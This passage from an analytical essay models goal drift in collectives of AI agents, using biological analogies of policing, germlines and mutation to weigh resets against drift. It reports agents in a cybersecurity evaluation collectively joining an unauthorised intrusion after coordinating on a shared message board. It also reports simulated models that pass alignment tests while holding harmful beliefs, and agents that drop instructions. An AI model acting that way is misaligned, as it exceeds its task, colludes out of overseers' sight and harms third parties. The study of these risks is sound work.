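Policing and fidelity are therefore substitutes, so a collective that has more of one gains less from the other. But policing also takes up output. If it takes 3%, the drift-tolerant collective ends the year at 95.5% of its full output. It beats a rival that uses 5% of its output on resets but loses to one that uses 4%. Frank's condition for policing to spread, r < 1 − c, reflects a similar trade-off, since close relatives restrain themselves without policing.

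One kind of protection can also weaken another. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) models organisms in which one trait does a job and another shields its performance from disturbances. Better shielding weakens selection on the first trait, which often evolves to use fewer resources and perform worse. If the same happened in an AI collective, good policing would let members become less faithful to their goals, until the collective could no longer manage without policing.

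Evolution may also be slow to find the best level of policing. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, found stable mixtures in which some members police and others don't. In their model, reaching the optimum takes on the order of 1/(mutation rate)² generations, or about a million if one copy in a thousand mutates. An AI collective could instead choose its level of policing.

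Daily resets would be wasteful at this rate of drift. Suppose one reset uses up R days of output. Resetting every T days then loses a fraction R/T of output to the resets and about hdT/2 to the drift between them. The total loss is smallest when T is √(2R/(hd)). If R is 0.05 and h is 0.5, the best interval is about 14 days, and the total loss is 0.7% of output, compared with 5% for daily resets. With policing (h = 0.05), the best interval rises to about 45 days. The calculation leaves out what members forget at each reset. This is Hanson's main objection, and including it could make R much larger for specialists.

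Mammals save resources in a different way, by copying DNA more accurately only in the germline, where they reduce mutations per division by up to tenfold. *Rapid Accumulation of Mutations in Growing Mycelia of a Hypervariable Fungus* notes that greater accuracy in every cell would use extra resources throughout the body. A collective could similarly save resources by checking its saved states thoroughly and its working copies lightly.

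A model of the germline has the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and output. In *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003) calculate a body's fitness by multiplying the number of cells available for its work by 1 + βf, where f is the share of cells that cooperate and β is the benefit of cooperation. If β is 3 and 80% of a body's 100 cells cooperate, its fitness is 340. A separate germline that raised that share to 95% would increase fitness to 366 if it took five cells away from the body's work, but would reduce it to 327 if it took 15.

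### Tasks that one member can ruin

Some jobs fail if a single member drifts, for example by leaking a password that all the members share. If each member independently has a probability d of drifting during a one-day job, the chance that none of n members drifts is (1 − d)^n. With d = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 members, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. For 10,000 members to have a 90% chance, d would have to fall to about 0.00001.

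For jobs like this, the rate of drift limits the size of a group, so cutting drift tenfold allows a group ten times as large. A collective that never reset its members could hardly do such jobs, because after a year even a group of ten would have only a 2.6% chance that nobody had drifted. Policing helps only if it stops a drifted member before it does damage. If it did so 95% of the time, a group of 1,000 would succeed on 95% of days and a group of 10,000 on 61%. But many large jobs, such as the computer-checked proofs, are less fragile.

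Biological models also link group size to accurate copying. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko simulated selection within and between groups in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution* (2020). The two kinds of selection balance when N × m^α equals a constant, where N is group size and m is the mutation rate. In their earlier models of protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, α was about one half, so doubling a group's size required cutting the mutation rate to a quarter to maintain the balance.

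This condition is stricter than in the password example, where halving drift is enough. But α varies. When selection is weak, it approaches 1 if members either cooperate or don't, and 0 if they can cooperate to different degrees. When α is near 0, more accurate copying hardly increases the size a group can sustain.

Very small groups can tolerate a high mutation rate. In *Games of multicellularity*, Kaveh, Veller and Nowak (2016) analysed pairs of cells that stay together after division. Their formula implies that, in a simple game where helping has a cost C and gives the partner a benefit B, cooperators outnumber cheaters if the mutation rate is below (B − C)/2B. This threshold is 33% if the benefit is three times the cost, and 4.5% if the benefit is only a tenth greater than the cost.

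The password calculation also assumes that members drift independently, which may be badly wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated environment. About 700 later joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If each agent had independently had a 0.1% chance of taking part, we would expect only one or two to join.

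The agents had set up a shared message board. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the intrusion as outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the intrusion clearly unethical and refused.

Shared drift has opposite effects on the two defences. If all 10,000 members drift together or not at all, with a 0.1% chance per day, they complete the one-day job 99.9% of the time. But when they do drift, policing fails, because the members doing the policing have drifted too.

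### Drifted members that multiply

Drift becomes more dangerous if drifted members spread. Suppose one member in 10,000 has drifted, and drifted members increase by 5% per period relative to loyal ones. They will make up half the collective after about 189 periods, but only about 4 in 10,000 after 30 periods. A reset at that point could remove them before they did much harm.

Drifted members take over faster if loyal members keep drifting. If 0.1% of loyal members drift each day and drifted members have a 5% daily advantage, drifted members make up half the collective in about 80 days, compared with 693 days if they had no advantage. Even with that advantage, resetting everyone every 30 days would keep the drifted share below 7%.

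The advantage could also be zero, since AI agents don't normally copy themselves. But goals can spread by persuasion too. Chassang compares the agents' message board to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can spread antibiotic resistance between bacteria, sometimes of different species. Resetting the agents would not remove a goal still written on the board, so the collective would also have to clean its shared records.

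Chassang also built the published model that comes closest to policing among AI agents whose goals drift. It has 100 farms, each run by an agent that follows a short list of written principles. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, so they must trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant land. Each new farm inherits the principles of the farm that expanded. All the agents also revise their principles each round, and a quarter of the agents have one principle rewritten from scratch.

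At the start, every farm had to send people at least half its beer. In some runs, farms also refused to trade with partners that did not promise to share. "Norm enforcers" went further and rejected partners that were not selective about whom they traded with. "Pragmatic" enforcers relaxed these restrictions when sharing became rare. The totals below are for 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Starting principles | Total beer | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people |
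|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Share and refuse non-sharers | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcers | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Policing preserved more of the original goal but reduced total output by 7% to 23%, because farms turned down productive trades. It only delayed the decline in the share sent to people. In the last 20 rounds, that share averaged about 6% across the runs without pragmatic enforcement, and it declined under pragmatic enforcement too.

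Chassang's mathematical version helps explain why. Suppose sharers give away half their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms. Selfish farms then grow faster once they exceed a third of the population, while sharers grow faster only once they exceed two-thirds. Repeated mutations can therefore turn a sharing population selfish much more easily than they can turn it back. Farms that share and enforce only while they are a large majority don't have this disadvantage. In theory, if mutations are extremely rare, a population of these enforcers and selfish farms spends at least about half its time made up almost entirely of enforcers, who then share.

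The farms never return to a saved version of their principles, so these results show what policing can do without resets. Resets would not solve another problem, which is that the goal of sending beer to people slows a farm's growth. Farms that started with sharing alone invested 14,645 units in expansion, while pragmatic enforcers invested 8,828. If the two populations competed for land, the first, whose goal eroded faster, would have about two-thirds more to invest.

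Keeping goals fixed therefore helps a collective compete only if the goals themselves don't hold it back. A collective could avoid this problem by expanding first and sending the beer later, but it would then have to preserve its original goal accurately throughout the expansion.

Market competition may also fail to police agents well. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) models an economy in which firms use AI to help produce more AI. Unless the systems are perfectly transparent, machines that steer production towards more machines displace those that serve consumers. In the only stable outcome, consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

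Resetting AIs to a saved state is only as reliable as the check on that state. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations in which models that scored well on alignment tests left more copies. When the scores were unrelated to the models' real value, harmful beliefs that scored well rose from an expected 25% of beliefs to about 35%. When scores matched real value perfectly, such beliefs disappeared. These models copied themselves exactly, so they passed on whatever the tests had missed. In a more complex version with mutation, deception fell significantly only when both the tests and the evaluators kept improving.

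Competition between groups can make up for some of these failures if it is strong enough. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) analyses a threshold that depends on how much a member gains by defecting and how much a group gains from cooperation. In one version, groups change so fast internally that each group consists only of cooperators or only of defectors before the groups compete. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod, 2022) reviews models in which policing and a separate germline strengthen selection between groups relative to selection within them. Frequent resets should have a similar effect, because they give drifted members less time to spread between rounds of competition.

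### When tolerating drift speeds growth

After a year without resets or policing, the drift-tolerant collective in the first example produces 85% of its full output. A rival that reset its members without losing any output would produce 18% more. But if the drift-tolerant collective's output grew 1% faster per period, because its members keep what they learn and try more approaches, it would catch up in about 17 periods.

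This assumes that drift stops at 30.6%. If drift continues and each period is a month, the goal-preserving collective's advantage keeps widening, and the drift-tolerant collective needs about 50 months to catch up. The lead could also compound if collectives spend their output on more computers. With growth of 10% a period, producing 15% less would reduce the drift-tolerant collective's growth by about 1.5 percentage points, more than the one point it gains from learning.

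Low fidelity sometimes wins for a time in bacteria. In a long experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, six evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than their ancestor's. Most of these lineages later evolved lower rates again, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation* explains that bacteria with high mutation rates can do well in new or changing conditions, where useful mutations are in short supply. Once a population is well adapted, most mutations are harmful, so high rates become a disadvantage. High mutation rates also made cooperation break down faster in *Pseudomonas*. But in a simulation in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, extremely low mutation rates could harm cooperation more than moderate ones.

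A bacterium cannot reduce harmful mutations without also reducing useful ones. An AI collective might avoid a similar trade-off by fixing its goals and letting its skills change, if the two are separable. But suppressing change in the parts can limit the whole. The alga *Volvox carteri* prevents conflict by stopping most of its body cells from dividing or taking on new roles after early development, and Michod and colleagues think this has affected the lineage's ability to evolve.

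Fixed goals don't require uniform behaviour, though. *Alignment by Socialization* considers lineages that divide their copies between two actions. Suppose each action triples an agent's copies under one set of conditions and leaves none under the other, and the two actions succeed under opposite conditions. A lineage that always takes the same action dies out the first time conditions don't suit that action, while one that splits evenly grows by half every period. A collective could split its members between actions in this way without changing their ultimate goals.

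### What each position assumes

Shulman, Hanson and the writers who think selection cannot be held off give no values for these quantities, but their arguments imply rough ones.

| Quantity | Shared goals will win | Rules can replace shared goals | Selection cannot be held off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (d) | Very low | Higher among specialists | Never zero | Short tests of AI agents |
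| Loss from a drifted member (h) | Large | Small under good rules | Grows as drifted members spread | Policing measured in insects, simulated for AI |
| Cost of fidelity (k) | Small | Large, because skills are lost | No amount is enough | A guess for AI |
| Advantage of drifted members | Removed by resets | Limited by law | Always positive | Measured in moulds and amoebae, assumed for AI |
| Extra growth from tolerating drift | Small | Possibly large | Large enough to force risky changes | Seen in bacteria, a guess for AI |

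Theoretical arguments do little to settle how fast goals would drift. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve entire minds and build extremely stable institutions, which supports a very low rate of drift. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, agrees that agents have strong reasons to preserve their goals but thinks this would be very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones.

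Existing tests are too short to reliably detect a low rate of goal drift. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of drifting at each step, 97% of 30-step runs like those of Menon and colleagues would show no drift.

The rate of drift also varies. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, agents drifted more after spending longer on a different goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but mostly resisted pressure to drop those values. A collective would therefore preserve goals more easily if they fit its members' training.

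Detecting drift may sometimes take little effort. When agents in the share-trading test were asked to state their goals, their answers closely matched the measured drift. Asking agents about their goals could therefore reduce k, at least while drifted agents have no reason to lie.

The rate of drift could change the result more than any of the other quantities. If the rate were one in a million per day instead of one in a thousand, a collective could run for a year without resets or policing and lose less than 0.02% of its output, even with h at 0.5.
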